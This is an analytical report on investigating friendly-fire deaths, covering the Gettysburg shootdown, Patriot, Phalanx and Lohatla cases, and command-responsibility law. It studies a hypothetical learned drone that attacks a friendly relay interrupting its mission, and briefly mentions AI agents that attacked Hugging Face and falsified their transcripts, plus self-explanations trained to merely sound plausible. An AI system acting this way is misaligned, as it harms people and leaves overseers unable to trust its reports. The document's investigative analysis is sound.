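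The short summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a crew that did not challenge the captain forcefully enough, and poor cohesion across the group. It omits the faulty equipment, so anyone who read only the summary would attribute the incident to human failures alone.

Investigators could not directly check the lost jet's identification equipment because the Navy never recovered the aircraft, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

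#### Whether the captain lost his command

Hodges almost certainly finished a normal tour. He had taken command in February 2023, about two years before the handover, which Navy officials described as on schedule, according to Military.com's February 2025 report. Marine Corps Times writes that he "was relieved from his post in January 2025", which sounds like a dismissal, but the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) uses "relieved" in the routine naval sense, in which every new captain relieves the last one. When the Navy did dismiss Truman's captain after a collision in February 2025, it publicly cited a loss of confidence.

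The Navy may still have punished Hodges or others in another way. It says only that it took "appropriate accountability actions", and it blacked out the relevant parts of the report. Accounts of the shootdown reached social media, and the investigators found that the aircrew were upset by an apparent lack of accountability and of action to prevent another shootdown.

The changes the Navy has disclosed concern training. The admiral who oversaw the investigation wanted dozens of units to receive the report, and a new Office of Warfighting Advantage is supposed to build the lessons of such accidents into future exercises.

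### The losses of 2026

US forces have lost at least four more jets to friendly fire since then, all during the war with Iran. Three were F-15Es that went down over Kuwait in March 2026. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* cites unnamed sources who attribute the pilot's earlier shootdown to Kuwaiti friendly fire. Neither the US nor the Kuwaiti government appears to have published findings from an inquiry.

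Instruction 6055.07 requires the American regional commander to order a legal investigation even when an ally fired, because the definition of friendly fire covers "friendly forces". But if Kuwaiti forces fired, Kuwait holds the launch records and commands the witnesses, so American investigators would depend on an ally's goodwill, as the British coroner did in the Hull case.

The fourth jet was an F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Two days later, US Central Command gave a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The pilot was in good condition. The full investigation had only just begun, and it was still unclear whether anything had hit the jet.

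### What investigators would need from a learned weapon

The Gettysburg investigators could ask Hodges what he saw and why he fired. After the relay-station deaths, investigators would have to get the equivalent answers from records held by several organisations.

| Record | What it could settle | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data, as the network received it | Whether the relay looked like a radar | The battalion, if the drone saved it |
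| The exact network and software on the drone | What this version does, as opposed to a later one | The army and the company |
| Command and radio logs | When the abort order arrived, and by what route | The battalion |
| The mission plan | Whether anyone had marked the ridge off limits | The battalion |
| Trial records | Whether testers ever put a relay within reach | The programme office |
| Scoring formula, simulator and training logs | Why the drone attacked things that interrupted it | The company |

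The drone's neural network is the easiest piece of evidence to lose. If the army retrains its drones every few weeks, the version that killed the crew may soon be gone, because each update overwrites the last. Someone must save a copy on the first day. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the whole file, lets investigators prove later that nobody has altered the copy.

Sensor data takes up a lot of space. A black-and-white camera that records 1,280 by 720 pixels 30 times a second, at one byte per pixel, produces about 100 gigabytes an hour. Saving only the last five minutes before each strike would take about 8 gigabytes, which a small memory card can hold. Compressed video would be smaller, but the network processed the uncompressed version, and small differences between the two can change a close decision. A drone that blows itself up has to transmit the data by radio before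 impact, and jamming may prevent that.

#### Replaying the flight

Investigators who have the network and its inputs can rerun the decision, which they could never do with Hodges. They feed the saved data through the frozen network and see whether it chooses the relay. The result may vary slightly because some systems include random choices and different chips round numbers differently, so investigators should run the test many times.

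An exact replay confirms what the drone did but does not explain why. To find the cause, investigators have to change one thing at a time. If they remove the abort order and leave everything else alone, a drone that had mistaken the relay for a radar would still attack, while a drone that attacks whatever interrupts its mission would fly past. If they then restore the order and make the relay look nothing like a radar, the drone that had misidentified the relay would fly past, and the drone that attacks interruptions would strike it. Together these tests would separate misidentification from goal misbehaviour quite well.

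The altered flights have to be run in a simulator, because once the drone behaves differently, the saved data no longer matches what its sensors would have picked up. The company's simulator never contained a relay within reach, so somebody would have to add one. A badly modelled relay might itself change how the drone behaves.

The rules on protected evidence also limit what safety investigators can share. Under Instruction 6055.07, an animation made purely from raw flight-recorder data is generally releasable after a security check, but simulated re-enactments that safety investigators use to analyse possible causes are privileged. By the same logic, the families could probably see the plain replay but not the altered flights that exposed the drone's goal. The legal investigators would have to repeat those tests with their own access to the network and the simulator.

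#### Getting the training records

The contractor holds the most important records, and Army investigators have little power to demand them. Investigators can have soldiers and federal employees ordered to testify, but under AR 15-6 they can only invite a contractor's staff to do so. A programme office can solve much of this problem by writing access to training records into the contract, before any deaths give the company reason to expect a lawsuit.

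Safety investigators may learn more because they can promise an engineer confidentiality. An engineer might then admit that the team had seen the drone attacking jammers and had not thought it important. The promise would also keep that statement out of any disciplinary case or claim. The scoring formula, however, would probably count as ordinary factual evidence, which the safety team should pass on, because it existed before the accident and is not part of anyone's confidential account.

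#### Why the drone's own account is weak evidence

The drone's records might include a label such as "communications station, 97% confidence". This shows how the drone classified its target, which helps investigators rule out misidentification, but not why it attacked. A designer could add a language model that explains each strike in plain English. The reports would be easier to read but not much more reliable, because the explanations would come from a separate process that nobody has shown to match the one that chose the target. If people rated the explanations during training, the model would have learned to produce ones that sounded sensible.

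Even a reading taken from inside the network can mislead, as it did with the CoinRun program. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also falsified some of their transcripts. Investigators should therefore treat a drone's stated reason as a lead and test it by repeating the flight under changed conditions. If the drone reports that it fired because the relay threatened it, they can remove the supposed threat and see whether it still fires.

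### Why inquiries tend to find human error

Investigators usually arrange an accident as a sequence of events and ask at each step what someone should have done differently. In the relay-station case, the timeline would start with the battalion commander putting the relay inside the drone's operating area without marking the ridge as off limits, then include the operator's doubts late in the flight and an abort order that needed a second signal. An investigator could use these facts alone to write a convincing report blaming the commander. The timeline might omit the company's decision, made years earlier and elsewhere, about how to score simulated flights.

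The American rules mildly encourage a focus on human error. Instruction 6055.07 requires every service to record human-error data under a common classification, and asks for equipment changes "especially" where they reduce human error. Its minimum accident categories include aviation, weapons and ground, but not learned behaviour. AR 15-6 encourages investigators to consider wider matters such as training, resources and leadership, though it does not mention weapon design. Investigators can send suspect parts to a laboratory, but the relay-station drone had no broken parts.

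The programme office's required hazard analysis should help, because that office knows the weapon better than most. But it also chose the performance requirement, which was based almost entirely on destroyed radars, so it has a reason to prefer a finding against the battalion. A second analysis by people with no stake in the drone would be worth the cost.

Findings of human error can still be correct. On the published evidence, Hodges had good reasons not to fire, and the inquiries into the 2003 Patriot shootdowns also had human decisions to examine. With a learned weapon, investigators can at least check how much a person's mistake mattered. They could replay the relay-station flight with the ridge marked as off limits. If the drone did not attack the relay, the commander's failure to mark the ridge was a cause of the deaths. If it attacked anyway, the marking would have made no difference,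 and an inquiry that examined only the commander's mistake would leave every other battalion in danger.

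## When automated weapons hit their own side: Patriot, Phalanx and Lohatla

The fullest public record of an automated weapon killing its own side concerns the Patriot, an American air-defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly jets and led a third to fire at it. Engineers had written the rules the Patriot followed, so investigators could read them. This makes these cases easier to analyse than the relay-station deaths, but nobody is known to have been punished.

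A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van in which two operators watch symbols on a screen. Software groups the radar's readings into tracks and labels each one as an aircraft or a type of missile. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience with the Patriot and similar systems, describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon in the legal sense.

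In 2003 the Patriots' job was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit the Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 over Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. It was still 22 March in Britain, so official documents use that date. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British Board of Inquiry's findings.

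The Tornado was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base from about 18,000 feet. The Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of a reply to an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) signal. Its programmers had based these criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, making them so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal, got no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

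The Tornado probably failed to reply because its IFF equipment had lost power, and some power failures of this kind gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the jet replied to any signal during the mission. The battery could send Mode 4 signals but could not use Mode 1, the simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though loading them would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled both modes.

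The board also blamed the battery's "autonomous" operation, meaning its isolation from headquarters rather than automatic firing. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew contacted their battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery. They lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which the board thought would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

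According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide, and if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The board had the jet's data recorder and witness statements, so its figure is probably more reliable, although the two figures may cover different intervals. A minute would have been long enough to check again, but the army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to spot false alarms.

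Both governments released their findings on 14 May 2004, when Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, reported the board's conclusions to Parliament. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder. It found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, IFF procedures, isolation, and firing doctrine and training. The investigators had shared their evidence, so the two governments disagreed less about the facts than about how far back to look for causes.

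### The F-16 that fired first

The next day, 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile that damaged the radar, Fox News reported. Nobody was hurt, because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery (Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003)). Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, thought the pilot had done the right thing and might have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one.

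It is unclear how involved the Patriot's crew was in the lock. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) says they took cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the system on automatic. If so, only the F-16's pilot could exercise any judgement. But Robert Riggs, a reporter who was with the battery, recalled that people there mistook the F-16's missile for a mortar attack, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. StrategyPage may therefore have mistaken the F-16's strike for earlier mortar fire that made the crew take cover. Riggs also said that the incoming missiles operators saw on their screens sometimes did not exist.

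In this case, friendly forces harmed the automated weapon. Its behaviour had made it look like an enemy, and friendly pilots were already wary of it. In his last e-mail home, Navy pilot Lieutenant Nathan White named avoiding the Patriots as one of his top concerns (UPI 2003).

### Lieutenant White's F/A-18

On 2 April, two Patriot missiles killed White near Karbala as he flew an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The two accounts of how this happened implicate different people.

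*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) gives Central Command's account. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile and judged that it was heading towards the battery and the troops under its protection. Each report made the others seem more certain, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The public summary does not explain why both batteries and the command centre mistook a plane for a much faster missile.

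In Hawley's account, after the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that was not there, an error that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. It fired PAC-3s, a newer type of missile that carries its own radar and destroys its target by hitting it. Their radars found White's jet instead of a ballistic missile.

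Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had proposed a similar cause. His paper *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* shows how two similar radars working close together could create a "ghost" target when both tracked the same aircraft. Postol also argued that the interceptors had changed course sharply to reach the jets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). One would expect such a turn if the interceptors had been launched at something else.

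Hawley's version explains more, and his research team read the boards' reports, though he published this account 14 years later. It also changes the question of responsibility. In Central Command's version, people misread their screens and ordered a shot. In Hawley's, software produced a false target, an officer gave an order without realising that it would launch missiles, and a missile then selected the target it hit. If interference between their radars affected all the batteries, their agreement would also have been much weaker evidence than it seemed, because their detections would not have been independent.

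Neither account reports whether anybody sent White's jet an IFF signal, or how long the crews had to decide. In Hawley's version, the signal may not have mattered much, because the crews thought they were facing a ballistic missile, which carries no transponder.

An Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for failing to abort the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board, unlike the director, knew the outcome. In December 2004 Central Command's spokeswoman announced that "no disciplinary action was warranted", so the general probably never issued the reprimand. White's family had waited more than 20 months for the findings. His father, a former combat pilot, did not want anyone punished.

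### What the Army knew before the war

The Army had plenty of warning about the Patriot's automatic mode. The mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. Before units first received the Patriot in 1984, Hawley worked on studies that supported the view that automatic mode was too "brittle", or unreliable in unusual situations, for use against aircraft. In its original guidance, the Army told units not to use automatic mode.

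This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic because Iraqi Scud missiles came in too fast for people to manage each step. Crews reportedly had near misses with friendly aircraft, but there were no shootdowns. The Army came out of the war very confident in the system, then put less experienced people in the crews and cut their training.

Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against this course. After the shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. This is Hawley's own account of an unpublished paper, so hindsight may have shaped it. The Army published Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, nine years before the war, so he was certainly working on the problem by then.

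Other evidence does not depend on Hawley's foresight. A series of operational tests had shown that the Patriot misclassified aircraft and missiles. Software upgrades only partly fixed the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had also performed badly in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the will and money to fix it.

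The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that the Army had held only four operational tests of the PAC-3. Two of seven missiles destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow, and four missed or failed to launch. These figures measure how well the missile hits its targets but don't measure how well the system avoids hitting friendly forces.

#### How rare the failures were

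US Patriots engaged targets 11 times in the war. Nine of the targets were ballistic missiles and two were friendly jets, so 18% of the engagements were friendly fire. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, so the Patriots shot down only one friendly jet per 20,500 sorties. By the same 3/*n* rule that applies to drone trials, testers would have needed about 61,500 flights without a shootdown to rule out a rate that low, which is more than any test programme could have run.

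Testers could still have found the problem, because the failures were not spread evenly over those flights. A few test flights by jets with silent transponders, descending towards an isolated battery, might well have exposed the failure that killed the Tornado's crew. To find the cause of the second shootdown, testers would have needed several radars operating close together. John Pike, director of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned on using them that way.

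The Defense Science Board estimated that there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, a large share of alarms will be false even if the classifier is very accurate. If a system recognises every enemy missile and mislabels only one friendly flight in 4,000, about half of its alarms will be false. Crews who trusted each alarm were relying on the software's accuracy, but they also needed to consider how rare enemy missiles were.

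### Why crews trusted the machine

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to explain what he saw as the operators' "absolute trust in automation". The researchers traced it to choices designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

Automation had turned the crews from operators into supervisors. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, use a ten-step scale of automation on which this change can look small. At step 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At step 6, the person has a limited time to veto it. The Patriot's two modes resemble these neighbouring steps, but the second requires quite different work. The supervisor must stay alert through long, uneventful hours, notice the one occasion when the computer is wrong, and understand it well enough to overrule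 it in seconds. Hawley considers people very poor at this.

Training did not prepare the crews for it. The Army's own board criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" and considered the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with an undertrained crew is, in practice, fully automatic. This is a serious problem for any approval process that treats a human supervisor as a safeguard, as Directive 3000.09 does in its exemptions for defensive weapons.

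### What changed, and how soon

Commanders in the field made the quickest changes. Within days of the first shootdown they put the launchers on standby, which may have helped cause the second. After White's death, the Air Force barred the Patriots from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. They did not fire again in that war. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, so the rule prevented friendly fire largely by leaving the Patriots unable to defend against missiles. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas they defended. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

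Britain's changes were narrower. The board made 12 recommendations, and the commander who reviewed them added an IFF check for every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The ministry was putting these into effect by May 2004.

The Patriot itself took longer to fix. The Defense Science Board's panel, which finished its work in June 2004, called for a repaired Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft, better links with other air-defence systems, and more control for operators. The Army developed new software and a larger command post, and tested them in 2006. According to Hawley, friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were "still all-too-frequent" in the test, and his team came under enormous pressure to support releasing the software with a promise to solve the problems later.

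One reason for the delay was a gap in the Army's rules. If a test revealed faulty equipment, the programme manager had to produce a plan to repair it, and an independent evaluator checked on progress. But if the fault was in training, the evaluator could notify the responsible commands but not require them to act. By 2017 crews were practising on incidents like those of 2003 and learning to question the computer, though the Army had not made the training much longer. Similar errors still occurred in tests whenever events did not follow the script.

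### Where responsibility settled

| Who | Part in the Patriot shootdowns | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Battery crews | Followed their training and trusted the software | No discipline |
| Tactical director | Ordered the launchers to ready and did not abort the missiles | Reprimand recommended; Central Command chose no discipline |
| Field commanders | Relied on automatic mode; operated a battery without its communications equipment | Patriots lost the authority to fire without Air Force approval |
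| Raytheon, the main contractor | Developed the system and its upgrades | No penalty in the published findings |
| Army offices that set requirements and training | Left known misclassification problems partly unsolved | No penalty in the published findings |

The crews had a good defence, since they did roughly what the Army had taught them. Their trainers could reply that they had not fired the missiles. Raytheon's spokesman told MIT Technology Review that two of the main shortfalls in 2003 went beyond the Patriot. He quoted the Defense Science Board accurately but left out its third shortfall, which included the Patriot's own software and displays.

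It would have been hard to single out one culprit fairly, because the decisions to use broad missile criteria, tolerate misclassification in tests and shorten the training were spread over two decades. The published inquiries describe these decisions but do not identify who made them. To discourage such decisions in future, the Army would have needed a record of who saw each test result and what they decided to do about it.

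### Phalanx guns

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that warships use as a last defence against missiles. It can search for, track and fire on targets by itself. It classifies them mainly by how they move and does not use identification friend or foe (IFF), so the crew must decide when it is safe to switch it on.

On 10 October 1989, the USS El Paso used its Phalanx gun against a target drone in an exercise off the American east coast. The gun hit the drone, but treated the falling wreckage as a continuing threat and fired again with the USS Iwo Jima in the line of fire. The rounds struck the Iwo Jima's bridge, killing an officer and wounding a petty officer.

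During the Gulf War, on 25 February 1991, an Iraqi anti-ship missile flew towards the battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal-coated strips that confuses enemy radar. The chaff also confused the radar of the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett. The gun, in automatic mode, fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri without killing anyone.

In the third case, a Japanese destroyer, the Yugiri, shot down an allied American plane during an exercise in the Pacific on 4 June 1996. The plane, an A-6 Intruder, was towing a target for the ship, but the ship's Phalanx gun hit the plane instead. Both aviators ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the plane was out of range.

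Only the last of these findings places responsibility on a person, and that is also the case in which an identifiable person gave a badly timed order. The gun on the El Paso followed a sensible rule, to keep firing at anything that still looked dangerous, but the rule took no account of what lay behind the target. The Iwo Jima was hit for that reason, not because the gun misidentified it as an enemy. In this respect the accident resembles the relay-station case more closely than the Patriot shootdowns do.

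### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and wounded 14 during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The gun jammed, then swung round and fired a short burst along the line of neighbouring guns, where the soldiers were.

Early press reports suggested that the software was at fault, because the gun could aim under computer control. Richard Young, whose company had worked on upgrades to the army's air-defence guns in the 1990s, told reporters that he had seen one go out of control several times during trials. He said the testers had put up steel poles with a rope between them to stop the gun from swinging, and it had knocked the poles down. In findings made public in January 2008, the military's board of inquiry instead blamed a mechanical failure, in which a small pin in the gun's turning mechanism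 had sheared.

Who may be responsible depends on which explanation is correct. If a pin sheared, it may be the manufacturer or the maintenance crew. If Young was right that the gun had swung uncontrollably in earlier trials, it may be whoever accepted the gun and allowed people to stand within its arc. Even if the pin sheared, a barrier that physically limited the gun's movement might have saved the soldiers. According to the official finding, the gun broke down and did not select the soldiers as targets, although popular accounts often call Lohatla a killing by a robot.

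### What carries over to learned weapons

The human problems will be almost the same with learned weapons. Crews will still trust a system that is usually right, and a learned weapon may be right more often than the Patriot was, which would make its rare errors harder to catch. Supervisors will still lose their links to headquarters. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems rather than operator problems, and that the conditions for oversight are largely set when a system is fielded. The Patriot's history supports this, since a better crew might have saved the Tornado but could not have narrowed the criteria in the software.

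Quick repairs in the field are also likely to be risky for learned weapons. Putting the launchers on standby turned an order to get ready into an order to fire, although the change was meant to give people more control and had looked like a pure gain in safety. The battalion in the relay-station case made a similar change for the same reason when it put a relay on the ridge to keep the operator in touch with the drone.

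The main difference between the Patriot and a neural network is that investigators could read the Patriot's rules. The British board could therefore conclude that the missile criteria were too broad and would be improved by basing them on the weapons Iraq actually had. A neural network that has learned to recognise missiles contains no list of criteria to narrow.

Remedies for misidentification would also be less effective against goal misbehaviour. A working transponder would have prevented the Tornado's misclassification, because the Patriot's rules gave weight to a friendly reply. A friendly reply from the relay would not by itself have stopped the relay-station drone. A fixed ban on firing at anything that sends a friendly signal would have helped, but only if the signal got through, and Mode 4 signals often didn't.

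Hawley writes from experience that specialists are poor at predicting when and how often automation will fail, but very good at predicting the kinds of error it will produce. Goal misgeneralisation is one such kind, so a programme office knows what to look for even if it cannot tell which object its drone will attack. This suggests a partial answer if a ministry objects that nobody can foresee what a learned weapon will do.

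Weapons that use machine learning may be easier to fix when a test late in development goes badly. Hawley complains that the Pentagon leaves most serious testing until a system is nearly finished, when it is too late to change the design. After the shootdowns, about three years passed before the Army tested the Patriot's new software. Retraining a drone can be much quicker. But a programme manager with a deadline would still have the same reasons as the Patriot's manager to promise a fix later.

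## Command responsibility and military discipline

The harshest known disciplinary proposal after the Patriot shootdowns was a formal reprimand, but criminal law allows much harsher punishment. When a weapon kills the wrong people, a court may be able to apply either the international doctrine of command responsibility or the military law of the commander's own country. The international doctrine hardly ever covers the accidental death of a force's own soldiers, but national military law does. Prosecutors have used it after friendly fire, mainly against the people most directly involved in the shooting.

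### What a prosecutor has to prove

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish, even if they did not order or want those crimes. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I obliges commanders to prevent breaches of the laws of war, suppress those that occur and report them. Commanders must also make sure their troops know the rules, according to the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders*. According to the ICRC, commanders who do nothing risk being held responsible for their inaction. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not free a superior from "penal or disciplinary responsibility" if the superior had enough information to foresee it and did not take all feasible measures to stop it.

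The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), has a more detailed version in Article 28.

| What the prosecutor must prove | In the relay-station case |
|---|---|
| The accused had effective control over the people who committed the crime | The battalion commander controlled the operator, but not the company or the programme office |
| Those people committed a war crime or another international crime | Nobody did |
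| The accused knew or should have known about it | The commander knew where the relay was, but the manual described attacks on radars only |
| The accused failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it | The commander could have marked the ridge as off limits, but there was nobody to punish |
| The crime resulted from the accused's failure to control those forces | Unclear, because the drone might have attacked a marked ridge too |

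Effective control means the practical ability to prevent or punish a crime, regardless of the formal chain of command. The doctrine applies at every level, from a front-line officer to the head of the armed forces, as the US Army lawyer Miller explains in *Command Responsibility* (2021). But the company's engineers and the programme office staff were best placed to discover the drone's goal, and none of them took orders from the battalion.

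The standard of knowledge depends on the treaty and the accused's position. The Protocol requires that superiors either knew or had information from which they should have recognised the breach. The Rome Statute requires only that a military commander "should have known" of the crimes. A civilian superior, such as a minister, must have known or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A minister who never opened a report on the drone's attacks on jammers would therefore be much safer from prosecution than a general who did the same.

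The Peace and Justice Initiative's *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility* notes some doubt about whether superiors are liable only if their failure helped cause the crime, although the Rome Statute's wording suggests that they are.

These disputes do not matter for the relay-station case, because nobody committed an underlying crime. The drone cannot commit a crime or be tried for one, and a commander's duty to refer a crime for prosecution makes sense only if there is a person to prosecute. The operator followed the procedure. The commander did not mean to hit the relay, and war crimes under the Rome Statute normally require intent and knowledge. Even a human gunner who shells friendly infantry by mistake has not committed a war crime.

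National law sometimes leaves a further gap. The Case Matrix Network counted at least 16 ICC member states that had written all or many of Article 28(a)'s requirements for military commanders into their own law. At least 50 others had some provisions on punishing commanders. The United States has not joined the ICC.

### Crimes against a force's own members

Deliberate violence against one's own side is harder to classify, and two international courts have reached opposite conclusions about it.

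In 2009 the Special Court for Sierra Leone tried three leaders of the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), a rebel group. Kleffner's *Friend or Foe?* describes three killings from the case. The victims belonged to the Armed Forces Revolutionary Council, a group of former soldiers allied with the RUF. RUF military police arrested one of them, Charles Kayioko, for not carrying a travel pass and shot him along with other detainees in February 1998. The RUF killed another after he tried to escape to Liberia, and executed the third after he came back late from a mission and argued about money.

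The judges found that Kayioko was *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, when he died, but ruled that his killing was not a war crime because the laws of war do not protect fighters from violence by their own forces. They considered such killings matters for national criminal law and human rights law. Nobody appealed this part of the judgment. The ruling would weaken the allied soldier at the relay's claim to protection under the laws of war, since the judges treated members of an allied group as the killers' own side.

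Kleffner considers the judges' reasoning unconvincing. They relied on the Third Geneva Convention, which covers prisoners of war, and an army cannot take its own soldiers prisoner. But other rules protect people because they are wounded or defenceless, whichever side they are on. Kleffner accepts that some rules concern only the enemy, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

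Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia leader, was charged at the ICC with the rape and sexual slavery of child soldiers in his own militia. The defence argued that crimes against members of the same force could not be war crimes. In *The Prosecutor v. Bosco Ntaganda* (2017), the appeals judges unanimously disagreed, finding no general rule in the laws of war that excludes a force's own members from protection.

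The judges pointed out that the First and Second Geneva Conventions protect the wounded, sick and shipwrecked of every side, including a party's own. They rejected the Sierra Leone ruling because it relied only on the convention on prisoners of war. They also gave little weight to two Dutch cases. In 1950, a court held that German occupying forces had not committed a war crime by killing a Dutchman who had joined them, a decision the judges thought was probably wrong. In 1948, a court reached the same result for a Japanese officer who had ordered the execution of a Japanese soldier, but the judges found that this decision rested on a postwar policy of prosecuting crimes against Allied nationals.

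They acknowledged the "seemingly unprecedented nature" of their conclusion and knew of no case in which a court had applied grave breaches, the most serious category of war crimes, to victims from the perpetrator's own force. According to the ICC's *Ntaganda case*, in July 2019 the court convicted Ntaganda of 18 counts, including rape and sexual slavery as war crimes.

The judges relied on another requirement, a link between the conduct and the armed conflict, to keep the law of war crimes from spreading too far. A court can consider, among other things, whether the perpetrator was a combatant, whether the act served a military campaign and whether it was part of the perpetrator's official duties. The relay strike would easily meet this requirement, but it would still not be a war crime, because the victims were healthy soldiers on duty and nobody meant to kill them.

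The *Ntaganda* ruling could matter if the facts were different. If the drone's first missile had wounded the crew and an officer with a working cut-off had deliberately let it strike again, a prosecutor could plausibly charge a war crime, because the First Geneva Convention protects wounded soldiers from their own army. Suppose instead that a commander knew the drone attacked relays and used a staffed one as bait. The crew would have been healthy when the missile hit, and the ruling does not settle that case, because it concerned only rape and sexual slavery, and the judges stressed that nothing can ever justify sexual violence. The natural charge would be murder under national law.

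### The dispute over a responsibility gap

There is a much larger debate, mostly about civilian victims, over whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from their surroundings will inevitably make mistakes that neither their makers nor their users can foresee. In his view, society must either do without such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for the harm they cause.

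Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that the aircraft could behave unpredictably, the commander could not control its choice of target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical, because in a just war someone must be responsible for each death. Human Rights Watch made a legal version of the argument in 2015, pointing out that a commander is liable only for crimes that a subordinate is capable of committing, and that the commander often could not have known what the weapon would do.

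The legal scholar Michael Schmitt argues that people are still responsible when no human controls a particular strike, because people decide how to program a weapon and where to send it. An operator commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack by knowingly sending a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers into a crowded area, and so does a commander who orders the attack. James Kraska, another specialist in the laws of war, holds that commanders are accountable for every weapon their forces use, whether or not it contains AI. The US government has taken a similar position. Miller reports that the American delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons opposed a requirement of "meaningful human control" as ambiguous and argued that the key issue was whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators.

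Miller tries to make this position more concrete. Designers should ensure that commanders can understand what a weapon can and cannot do, limit where and how long it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected. Commanders also have a duty to seek information that is reasonably available and may not rely on assurances they should know are unreliable.

The relay-station drone would meet only some of these conditions, because the commander could restrict when and where it operated but did not understand its limitations. Miller's condition on investigations might be the most useful. It could not have saved the first crew, but once investigators had identified the drone's goal, a commander who knew this could not claim to be surprised by a second attack.

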